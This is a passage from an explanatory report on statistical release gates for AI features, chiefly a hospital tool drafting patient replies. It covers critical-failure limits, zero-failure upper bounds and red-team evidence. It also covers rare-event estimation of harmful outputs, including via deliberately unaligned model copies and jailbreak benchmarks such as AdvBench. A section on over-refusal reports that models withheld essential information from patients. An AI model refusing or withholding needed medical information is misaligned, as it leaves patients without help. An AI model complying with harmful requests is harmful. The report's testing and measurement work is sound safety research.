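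A smaller part of HealthBench comes closer to what a gate needs. It covers 3,671 conversations and 34 important behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on, and testers can report the error rate for urgent cases separately. OpenAI published these urgent-case rates for its 2025 models and their predecessors, including 20.6% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. A successor, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' own conversations with AI. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on it, warns that such results cannot replace clinical trials.

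HealthBench also has a worst-case score. The tester has a model answer each question several times, keeps the lowest score for each question, and averages these scores across all questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that performance drops by about a third on this measure. The drop matters because a patient gets one reply, which could be the bad one. If a model has a 2% chance of missing an emergency each time it answers, the chance of at least one miss in ten answers is about 18%.

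However, the lowest-scoring answer may only be incomplete or clumsy, so a low worst-case score doesn't prove that it was dangerous. The hospital could apply the same idea directly to critical failures by generating ten drafts for each emergency and failing the case if any draft omits the ambulance. It would have to fix the number of drafts in advance, because each extra draft makes a failure more likely.

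Some errors are simple enough for a pass-or-fail mark. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 safety criteria, eight of which cover things a doctor must never do, such as giving codeine to a child. An answer either passes or fails these eight, while the others allow partial credit. The benchmark adds all the marks into a weighted total, so good answers elsewhere can offset a failure on one of the eight. The six models tested scored 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. The best of them came from Medlinker, which employs several of the researchers, so the ranking deserves some caution.

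### Separate gates for financial errors

In financial documents, the number of wrong characters is a poor measure of the damage they cause. If software reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, or misses the minus sign in front of a payment, nearly every character may still be correct. Lonkar therefore proposes separate gates for amounts, signs, currencies, identifiers (such as account numbers), reporting periods, the link between a value and its table row, and the evidence for each value in the original document.

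For each kind of critical field, the error rate is the number of wrong fields divided by the number tested. A missing value counts as wrong, and so does a correct amount with the wrong currency or customer. The software passes only if

Q ≥ τ, and U ≤ η for every critical gate

Q is the overall score and τ is its threshold. U is the highest plausible error rate for a gate given the test results, and η is the highest rate the company has agreed to accept. The rule uses U instead of the measured rate because a test with no errors doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

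Lonkar also proves that a weighted average cannot replace these gates, whatever the weights. If amounts carry 20% of the weight, a program that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 80%, and ranks above one that scores 75% on everything. An average can still help a company choose among programs that have passed the critical gates.

A further formula shows when a person should check a value. Let q be the probability that the value is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a check, and r the probability that it is still wrong after the check. Checking is worthwhile when

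q < 1 − r − c/L

If a check costs £2 and leaves 1% of values wrong, and an error could cost £20, checking is worthwhile when the software's confidence is below 89%. If an error could cost £20,000, that threshold rises to nearly 99%. The paper is purely theoretical, with no tests of these gates on real documents, so it can't show how many programs would pass or how well reviewers would perform.

### What the law requires

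The EU's AI Act leaves most decisions about which failures are critical to the provider, and Article 9 does not list any. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to test against thresholds set in advance, a duty that applies from December 2027 at the earliest. They must also identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which in the European Commission's current text include risks from foreseeable misuse. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall risk must be judged acceptable. A low overall risk is therefore not enough if one hazard remains unacceptable, which supports setting separate limits for different failures. Providers must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

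The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, citing in its recitals late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the things that can make a system high-risk, to exclude software intended only for convenience or efficiency. A tool meant only to save clinicians' time might therefore fall outside that definition, though it could still be high-risk if it is a medical device in its own right.

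The rules for medical devices may change again. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), from the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to medical devices, but the Commission could bring some of them back later.

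The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree future changes in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance on these "predetermined change control plans", the maker should describe each planned change, explain how it will test the change and what results would be acceptable, and assess the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. This is close to a release gate that a regulator has reviewed beforehand. It covers only the changes in the plan, so a hospital supplier could not use a plan for updating prompts to switch to a newer model.

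### Over-refusal and disputes over categories

One objection to a critical category is that it rewards caution too much. If a single harmful sentence can block a release but an unhelpful reply carries little penalty, developers will produce a feature that refuses difficult questions. Gringras's findings are consistent with this worry. When a doctor asked, five models covered 82.0% of the essential points that safety training might discourage, but when a patient asked, they covered only 68.9%. Coverage of other essential points hardly differed. This doesn't prove that safety training is the cause, because the two versions of each question also differed in wording and in some clinical details. The models with more safety training also didn't show a larger gap, though five models are too few to settle the question.

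The best protection is to set a separate limit on refusals. The hospital could allow needless refusals in no more than 2% of its 1,800 routine drafts, or 36 of them, and count a refusal in an emergency as a critical omission. It also needs a limit on needless alarm, because a candidate could avoid missing any emergency by telling every patient to call an ambulance. The test set should include cases where caution is the right answer, as *IatroBench* does with six of its scenarios. Gringras had set two standards for omissions in those six, and the models met one but failed the other, so a gate needs to specify in advance which standard determines whether a candidate passes.

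Another objection is that people will argue about what counts as critical, especially when a release depends on it. Clinicians do disagree about severity. Wu and colleagues report that their experts agreed on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, but they counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing with each other, even though those ratings mean that an omission could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively.

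The hospital can have most of these disagreements before the test, though it can't eliminate them. It could publish a short list of critical failures, with examples of cases that count and cases that don't, and treat any case its clinicians disagree on as critical until the medical director rules on it. Like the thresholds, the list has to be final before the test, so any later changes should apply only to the next candidate.

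Separate limits may also leave the hospital with no candidate that passes. A version cautious enough to meet the emergency limit might refuse too many routine questions, while one that answers more of them might miss too many emergencies. The hospital could then send emergency messages straight to a nurse instead of having the software draft replies, but it would need to test how reliably the software recognises emergencies.

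## What a test with no critical failures proves

Suppose the hospital's candidate drafts replies to all 80 emergencies in the test set, and every draft tells the patient to call an ambulance. The candidate has made no critical failures, but a feature that misses one emergency in 100 would also pass this test 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰). A clean result shows how high the true failure rate could plausibly be, but not that the rate is zero.

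### The upper bound and the rule of three

Let p be the true probability of a critical failure on one case. If the cases are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p rises, and the 95% upper bound, U, is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A test with no critical failures gives a 95% upper confidence limit, U, on the true failure rate. If the true rate were higher than U, the test would find no critical failures less than one time in 20. With 80 emergencies in the test, U is 3.7%. At 20 emergencies a week, a failure rate of 3.7% would mean about three dangerous drafts a month.

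When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ and e⁻³ is about 0.05. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about operations with no complications or have not yet had a disaster themselves. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. For the hospital's 80 emergencies, the rule gives 3.75%, close to the exact answer.

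The same formula gives the number of cases a team needs. For a bound of 0.1%, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is 2,995 cases. At 20 emergencies a week, the hospital would take nearly three years to collect them.

The bound is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. After 80 clean drafts, the beta curve from AGO, the Italian consulting firm's gate, would give an average failure rate of 1.2%, about a third of the bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds this pessimism, and that comparing options by their bounds can be misleading. For example, if neither model had failed, but the baseline had been tested on 2,000 emergencies and the candidate on only 80, the candidate's bound would be about 25 times higher. The smaller test would explain the difference, which would not be evidence that the candidate is worse.

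*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious bounds on a risk can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends starting from everything already known about the risk, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice for a neutral analyst, but the people who know most about a release candidate are often the people who want to release it. A cautious bound has the advantage of not depending on their opinion.

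### Why blocking on any failure favours small tests

An obvious rule is to block a candidate if the test finds even one critical failure. This rule becomes stricter as the test gets larger. The table shows what happens to a candidate that fails critically on 0.1% of cases.

| Cases tested | Chance that the version passes | Upper bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 90% | 3.0% |
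| 520 | 59% | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 12% | 0.14% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% |

A team with 100 test cases would release this version nine times out of ten, while a more careful team with 3,000 would almost always find a failure and block the release. The rule therefore gives teams a reason to test less. It also often blocks good versions in large tests. A version that fails on only 0.02% of cases has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

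The fix is to limit the upper bound on the critical failure rate instead of the number of failures, as Lonkar's gates for financial documents do. If the limit is 0.1%, a test of 100 cases cannot pass, because the upper bound is 3% even with no critical failures. The team has to hold the candidate and find more cases.

Under this rule a candidate can also pass with a few failures if the test is large enough. When a test finds one failure, U is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%. Keeping U below a limit of 0.1% then takes about 4,740 cases, or about 7,750 if the test finds three failures. These larger tests are less likely to reject good candidates. A version with a true failure rate of 0.02% would pass the 2,995-case test, which allows no failures, only 55% of the time, but would pass a 7,750-case test that allows three failures about 93% of the time.

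The team has to set both the number of cases and the number of permitted failures before it starts. Suppose it tests 2,995 cases, finds one failure, and then adds cases until it reaches 4,740. A version whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Engineers will want to correct any critical failure they find, even a permitted one. But the corrected version is a new candidate and needs to be tested on fresh cases. Passing the same cases again is weak evidence, because the team has just changed the feature to pass them.

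Lonkar points out that if a company reports a 95% bound for each of several gates, it can't be 95% confident that all the bounds hold at once. One solution is to divide the 5% chance of error among the gates. With five gates, each would get 1%, and a test with no critical failures would need 4,603 cases per gate to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The release decision by itself doesn't need this correction, because a candidate that exceeds one of the limits must still pass the gate for that limit, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

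### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift a team's belief that a model is safe. (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its faults.) Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model is dangerous and fails at a rate p, or it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate, usually half of p. The odds of danger are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable. After n cases without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by

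Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A Λ near 1 means the test barely changes the odds of danger. Suppose the hospital regards a critical failure rate of 0.1% as dangerous and 0.05% as acceptable. After 80 emergencies with no critical failures, Λ is 0.96. If the medical director initially thought the two rates were equally likely, the probability of danger would fall only from 50% to 49%. If one of the 80 had instead produced a critical failure, the odds of danger would have roughly doubled, raising the probability from 50% to 66%.

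When failures are more frequent, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the dangerous failure rate, p, is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean run of 520 cases cuts the odds that the model is dangerous nearly 14-fold, because a dangerous model should have failed about five times. With the acceptable rate still at half of p, a clean run of n cases and a run with exactly one failure are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 cases and 0.87% for 80. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence.

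Once p is more than twice the crossover rate, even a single failure is evidence for the safer possibility. In the 520-case example, one failure cuts the odds of danger nearly sevenfold. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it only shows that the model probably fails on 0.5% of cases and not on 1%, and the hospital would accept neither rate for missed heart attacks.

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, within a fixed testing budget, its evidential ceiling. A team can work out the ceiling before it runs any tests. If a clean result has to bring Λ down to some threshold τ, the number of cases must be at least

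n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)], or roughly 2 × ln(1/τ)/p

Kaur assumes a test can include at most 100,000 independent cases, and asks only that a clean result halve the odds of danger. Even a test that large can't do this when the dangerous rate is below about one in 72,000. For failures that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The hospital has only 80 emergencies, so a clean result would halve those odds only if the dangerous rate is at least 1.7%.

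The threshold τ comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let O be the odds of danger before the test. Releasing is the cheaper choice when the odds after the test are no more than 1/L, so

τ = 1/(L × O)

The same reasoning set the line for human review in AGO, but here the starting odds are written out. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the starting odds are even, τ is 0.01. A test with no critical failures then needs 915 cases when the dangerous rate is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

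The starting odds can matter as much as the relative harm of an unsafe release and a delay. If the hospital considers an unsafe release 20 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds, it needs nearly 6,000 emergencies without a critical failure to decide between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If it starts at ten to one in favour of the candidate, it needs 1,386. An impatient team could choose favourable odds to justify the smaller test, so the hospital should agree on the odds and thresholds before testing.

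Like a confidence interval, these calculations assume independent cases, correct grading and a realistic test. They also consider only two exact failure rates, though the true rate could be any other value. Kaur assumed the rates for the benchmarks discussed in the paper rather than measuring them. The formulas are therefore better for choosing the size of a test than for declaring a particular model safe.

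### Near-duplicate cases and repeated drafts

Ten versions of the same message about chest pain, with only the patient's age changed, are not ten independent cases. If the candidate handles one of them correctly, it will probably handle the others too. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 0 when cases from the same source are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they always have the same result. For n cases in groups of m, the effective sample size is

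n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

If the hospital's 80 emergencies were ten variations on each of eight original messages, with an ICC of 0.1, they would count as about 42 independent cases. The upper bound after a test with no critical failures would rise from 3.7% to roughly 7%. Kaur notes that using the effective sample size in the formula for the bound is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

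In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much test scores vary when problems share a template. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school maths questions into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small maths model on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Going from five problems per template to ten, without adding templates, reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

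The effect depends on how alike the cases are. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project had much less in common. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to only 9.0 points.

Qiu recommends estimating the ICC from earlier results or a pilot, then widening the interval accordingly. For ordinary success rates, this restored the intervals' coverage on the most affected tests to between 93% and 98%. The method is harder to apply to critical failures, because a test with no failures provides no information about whether failures cluster. It is safer for the hospital to collect emergencies from as many different patients and conditions as it can than to pad the test set with rewritten copies.

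Copies can also get into a test set by accident. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, compared its 200 test questions by the short strings of characters they shared and found that only 162 were effectively unique. All the redundant questions came from a single source. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, the 520-prompt benchmark that Kaur uses as an example, are nearly identical to others. If those prompts added nothing, about 286 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to about 1%. This estimate is the most pessimistic one, because each cluster of copies is worth at least one prompt, but it shows that Kaur's conclusion that AdvBench is large enough for failure rates of 1% has little margin.

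Repeated drafts have the same weakness. If the hospital generates ten drafts for each emergency and none of the 800 fails, it still can't claim a bound of 3/800. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this by treating all the answers to one question as a single block when it calculates an interval.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how much information repetition adds when language models rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt. More repetition would not have helped much, because the effective number of independent ratings can never exceed 1/ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. With an ICC of 0.5, the limit is two, however many ratings the model gives.

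Published results don't always make clear whether failures are counted per prompt or per answer. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those answers were harmful. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per answer, which is the rate users would experience.

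### Testing hard cases on purpose

A team can learn more from each test by looking where failures are likely. Kaur imagines expert testers who attack a model and change their approach after each answer. Suppose they would find a serious fault in 90% of dangerous models but report one in only 10% of acceptable models. If they report none, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to one-ninth of what they were. If a dangerous model fails in 0.1% of cases, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 cases without a failure to lower the odds as much.

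Kaur made up those percentages, and the conclusion depends on them. If the testers also reported a fault in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would reduce the odds by only a third. The hospital could check its testers by giving them one version with a known fault and one it has good reason to trust. It would also have to count each campaign as a single trial, even if the testers sent a hundred messages, because each message depends on the answers before it.

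A campaign like this doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, the team can oversample hard cases and then correct for the oversampling, a method called importance sampling. The team weights each failure by the share of such cases in real use divided by their share in the test. Suppose 10% of real emergencies are hard to recognise, perhaps because the patient mentions chest pain only in passing. The hospital tests 400 hard cases and 400 easier ones, and the candidate fails on six of the hard cases and none of the others. Hard cases make up half the test, so each failure counts for 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the estimated overall rate is 6 × 0.2/800, or 0.15%.

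The easier cases still limit what the hospital can conclude. They make up 90% of real emergencies, and even with 400 clean results, their failure rate could be as high as 0.75%. They could therefore add as much as 0.67 percentage points to the overall rate, far more than the estimate. Oversampling hard cases saves work only if nearly all failures are among them.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that failures can be very concentrated. The researchers generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems and tested three fairly small models. For one model and problem, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method starts with random cases, shifts towards the values that produce failures, and then reweights the results. For the same precision, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing in the best case, and 4 to 16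 times fewer for another model and problem. It also found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 between models that all scored above 99.9%.

The method requires every input that could cause a failure to have some chance of being selected. Kim and colleagues ensure this by mixing in random cases. They also knew the correct answer to every problem and exactly how often each value should appear. They left out model-problem pairs with too few failures to measure. The hospital has no comparable list of everything that can vary in a patient's message. It could use the method to find weak spots, but any failure rate it calculated would depend on its guess about how common the hard messages are.

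### When the same message rarely goes wrong

Even when given the same message every time, a model may write a thousand good drafts and then a dangerous one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

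Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made a deliberately unsafe copy of each model by altering its internal activity. They sampled from the copy, which often gives harmful answers, and weighted each answer based on how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. Harmless-looking rewordings often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A very low failure rate on one patient's message about chest pain is therefore poor evidence of the failure rate on the next patient's. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial model would not have.

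This approach has several variations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from an altered distribution in which failures are more common. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and concentrate sampling on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards failure. They judge this from the model's internal activity, so their method also needs access to that activity.

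Any such estimate can be wrong in ways that matter for a gate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that some methods return exactly zero because they never find the failure, while others tend to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. The experiments used tiny models that predicted only single words or parts of words, but the point applies more widely. In a release gate, a false zero would look just like a clean result, so a method that errs on the high side is safer.

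Whether anyone needs to measure such rare failures depends on how many emergencies the feature handles. At 20 emergencies a week, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean about one dangerous draft per century at the hospital. For a supplier serving 1,000 similar hospitals, the same rate would mean about ten a year.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting failures in a large deployment from a test too small to contain them. The method first estimates the probability p that the model's answer to each test query will be harmful. Most probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger, and a bigger set of queries would probably include some that are larger still. The method then converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest. If the scores follow a common statistical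 pattern for extreme values, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query among, say, 90,000.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

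Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for spotting a problem that testing has missed, but they are too imprecise to show whether a failure rate is just above or below a limit. They also depend heavily on the ten worst queries in the test and assume that later queries come from the same source. To save money, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, though a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. A smaller experiment sampled full answers, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce harmful answers more than half the time.

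Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the results from 30% of them were good predictors of the worst failure rates in the other 70%. But the requests came from only 309 originals, each reworded 25 times, so a random split would put versions of the same request on both sides. Qiu warns against this kind of split because it can make a prediction look better than it is.

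The obstacle for the hospital is the number of drafts, since it would need hundreds for each of its 80 emergencies. It also could not fit the line if fewer than ten of those emergencies ever produced a failure.

### Making a failure common in order to measure it

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts with a model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, to stop a particular failure. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning shows which words became less likely. ALE reverses that change and continues past the original model until the failure is common enough to count.

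On the scale α, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the original is at 0, and higher values make the failure more frequent. In the paper's main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes a plain comparison, which does leak information this way.

ALE first generates answers at many values of α, without grading them, and measures how far their word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. From this it guesses where the failure rate is high but still growing by a steady factor with each step. It then generates 1,024 answers at that point and grades them. In the example the point was α = 4.5, where 124 answers failed, or 12%. The word probabilities in those failed answers also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, so ALE can extend the trend back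 down to the fine-tuned model:

estimated rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

The distance in the example is 5.5 steps. If each step divided the failure rate by five (a made-up slope), the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be about 0.0017%. At that rate, finding enough failures by grading ordinary answers could require hundreds of thousands of them.

The researchers checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Its estimates were within a factor of three for 37 of them. A competing method based on importance sampling was slightly more accurate on short pieces of code but needed about four times as many graded answers. ALE reduces answer generation much less than grading because its scan uses ungraded answers, so it helps most when grading takes the most resources.

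On longer pieces of code, one of the method's estimates was five times too high and another was about eight times too low. The low estimate is more worrying, because a gate with a limit of 0.1% would pass a model whose true failure rate was several times that. The method also produces an estimate rather than an upper bound, so a team would have to leave a wide safety margin below its limit. Importance sampling can do even worse when a failure takes several forms, because the altered model may hardly ever produce the form that matters. On one of the longer tasks, importance sampling underestimated the rate by a factor of more than 60.

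All the evidence for ALE comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, a few fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method needs full word probabilities from the model both before and after the training, and it works only if that training changed how often the failure occurs. The hospital's supplier might be able to meet those conditions, but the hospital couldn't. Even then, an estimate for one fixed message about chest pain would not cover the many other ways patients describe a heart attack.

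## Why an average score hides a failing subgroup

A slice is a defined subgroup of test cases, such as emergencies or messages in one language. The hospital's 2,000 test messages fall into three slices. The table shows how many drafts the graders accepted in each.

| Slice | Messages | Baseline passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,800 | 1,692 (94.0%) | 1,746 (97.0%) |
| Medication | 120 | 114 (95.0%) | 114 (95.0%) |
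| Emergencies | 80 | 74 (92.5%) | 60 (75.0%) |
| All messages | 2,000 | 1,880 (94.0%) | 1,920 (96.0%) |

If the hospital looked only at the total, it would release a candidate that fails 20 of the 80 emergencies, while the baseline fails six. At 20 emergencies a week, the candidate would produce about five unacceptable drafts instead of one or two. The drop in the pass rate is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 29 percentage points.

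### How the total can rise while emergencies get worse

The overall pass rate P is a weighted sum of the pass rates in the slices:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a slice's pass rate, and each w is its share of the test cases. With the hospital's shares of 90%, 6% and 4%, the total changes by

0.90 × 3 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × (−17.5) = 2.7 − 0.7 = 2.0 points

Routine messages count for so much of the average that the pass rate on emergencies could fall to 25% before the overall pass rate dropped to the baseline's 94%.

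The total correctly shows that the candidate writes 40 more acceptable drafts, but it gives every message equal weight. The candidate writes 54 more acceptable routine drafts but 14 fewer acceptable emergency drafts, so it is worse on balance if a bad emergency draft does more than about four times as much harm as a bad routine one.

Simpson's paradox is a different problem, in which one version scores higher in every slice but lower overall because the two versions handled different mixes of cases. Suppose the hospital compares live results, and the candidate has so far run mainly in a cardiology clinic. The baseline passes 846 of 900 routine messages (94%) and 75 of 100 emergencies (75%), or 92.1% overall. The candidate passes 480 of 500 routine messages (96%) and 400 of 500 emergencies (80%), but only 88% overall. Running both versions on the same messages prevents this reversal. It doesn't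 solve the problem with emergencies in the first example, where both versions answered the same 2,000 messages.

How useful a published overall score is to a hospital also depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11% for six models on 50 invented cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. The models recognised most of the emergencies but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could wait at home. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would score 50% on that test and 4% on the hospital's messages.

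### Failing subgroups in medical AI

Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification when nobody has labelled the failing subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It reports the model's AUC, the probability that the model rates a random X-ray with the condition as more suspicious than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one.

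A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung. The model therefore did better on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated than on untreated patients, whose lives could depend on the result. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected the easier group. In a separate test, a model for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, too few to affect the overall rate much.

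Tests of language models show similar gaps. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 recommendations about how urgently a patient needed care, 50 of them for high-risk cases. The table shows how often the advice was correct or acceptable. The figures for the other 100 cases are calculated from the published counts.

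| Model | All cases | High-risk cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62% | 82% |

All three models did worse on the high-risk cases. There were only 50 of these cases, so ChatGPT-5.5's seven-point gap could easily be due to chance, but Grok's 20-point gap probably isn't. Grok recommended care that was not urgent enough in 22% of high-risk cases, compared with 13.3% overall.

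A slice's score is also an average, so it can hide a failing subgroup too. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool gave 960 responses to variations on 60 invented cases and underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It handled well-known emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly, but it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes or impending respiratory failure to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. If most of the hospital's 80 emergencies were strokes and heart attacks, a good result on that slice would be weak evidence of good performance on less familiar emergencies.

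The way a patient writes can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam questions in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who described the illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% on the clinician's version, 54.6% on the financial one and 53.1% on the cultural one. In one case, the clinician's version read "no hallucinations", while the patient spoke of not seeing "phantoms or spirits". Most of the models took the patient's version as a sign of a dementia that causes hallucinations.

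The patients' versions were over twice as long as the clinician's, and the model that wrote them used a higher temperature setting, so voice may not explain the whole gap. But 84 of the financial versions also contained the original question word for word, and the models still scored 6.8 points lower on those than on the clinician's versions. The larger models were more accurate overall, but their gaps were no smaller. A hospital that tests only neat messages written by its own staff could easily miss a problem like this.

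Gaps between languages vary by model. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) gave five models 180 cases in English and French, and two physicians scored the answers out of 18. Four models scored lower in French, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average. OpenAI's o3 showed no clear difference, but its median score was a perfect 18 in both languages, so a difference would have been hard to detect. French has plenty of training text. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports significant disparities across 12 languages, particularly for those with little text available. Before attributing such a gap to the model, the hospital should check that its judge grades every language equally well.

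### Choosing the slices

The most direct way to choose slices is to start from known hazards. Clinicians list the situations in which a bad draft could do serious harm, and the hospital labels the test messages by situation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion. It lets a team agree on the slices before testing, but it misses hazards that nobody listed, including any that new treatments can introduce later.

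Data such as age, sex, language and clinic are easier to use because the hospital already has them. However, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the data developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about image features that nobody enters in the clinical records. For example, the hospital's records would show that a patient is 70 and speaks Polish, but not that the patient mentioned chest pain only in the last line of a message about parking.

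Reviewers can also look for patterns in the errors. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by reviewing the collapsed lungs that the model had missed and noticing that few of them had drains. This takes less work than labelling everything in advance, but it depends on the reviewer spotting the pattern, and a rare failure may appear only once or twice in the test.

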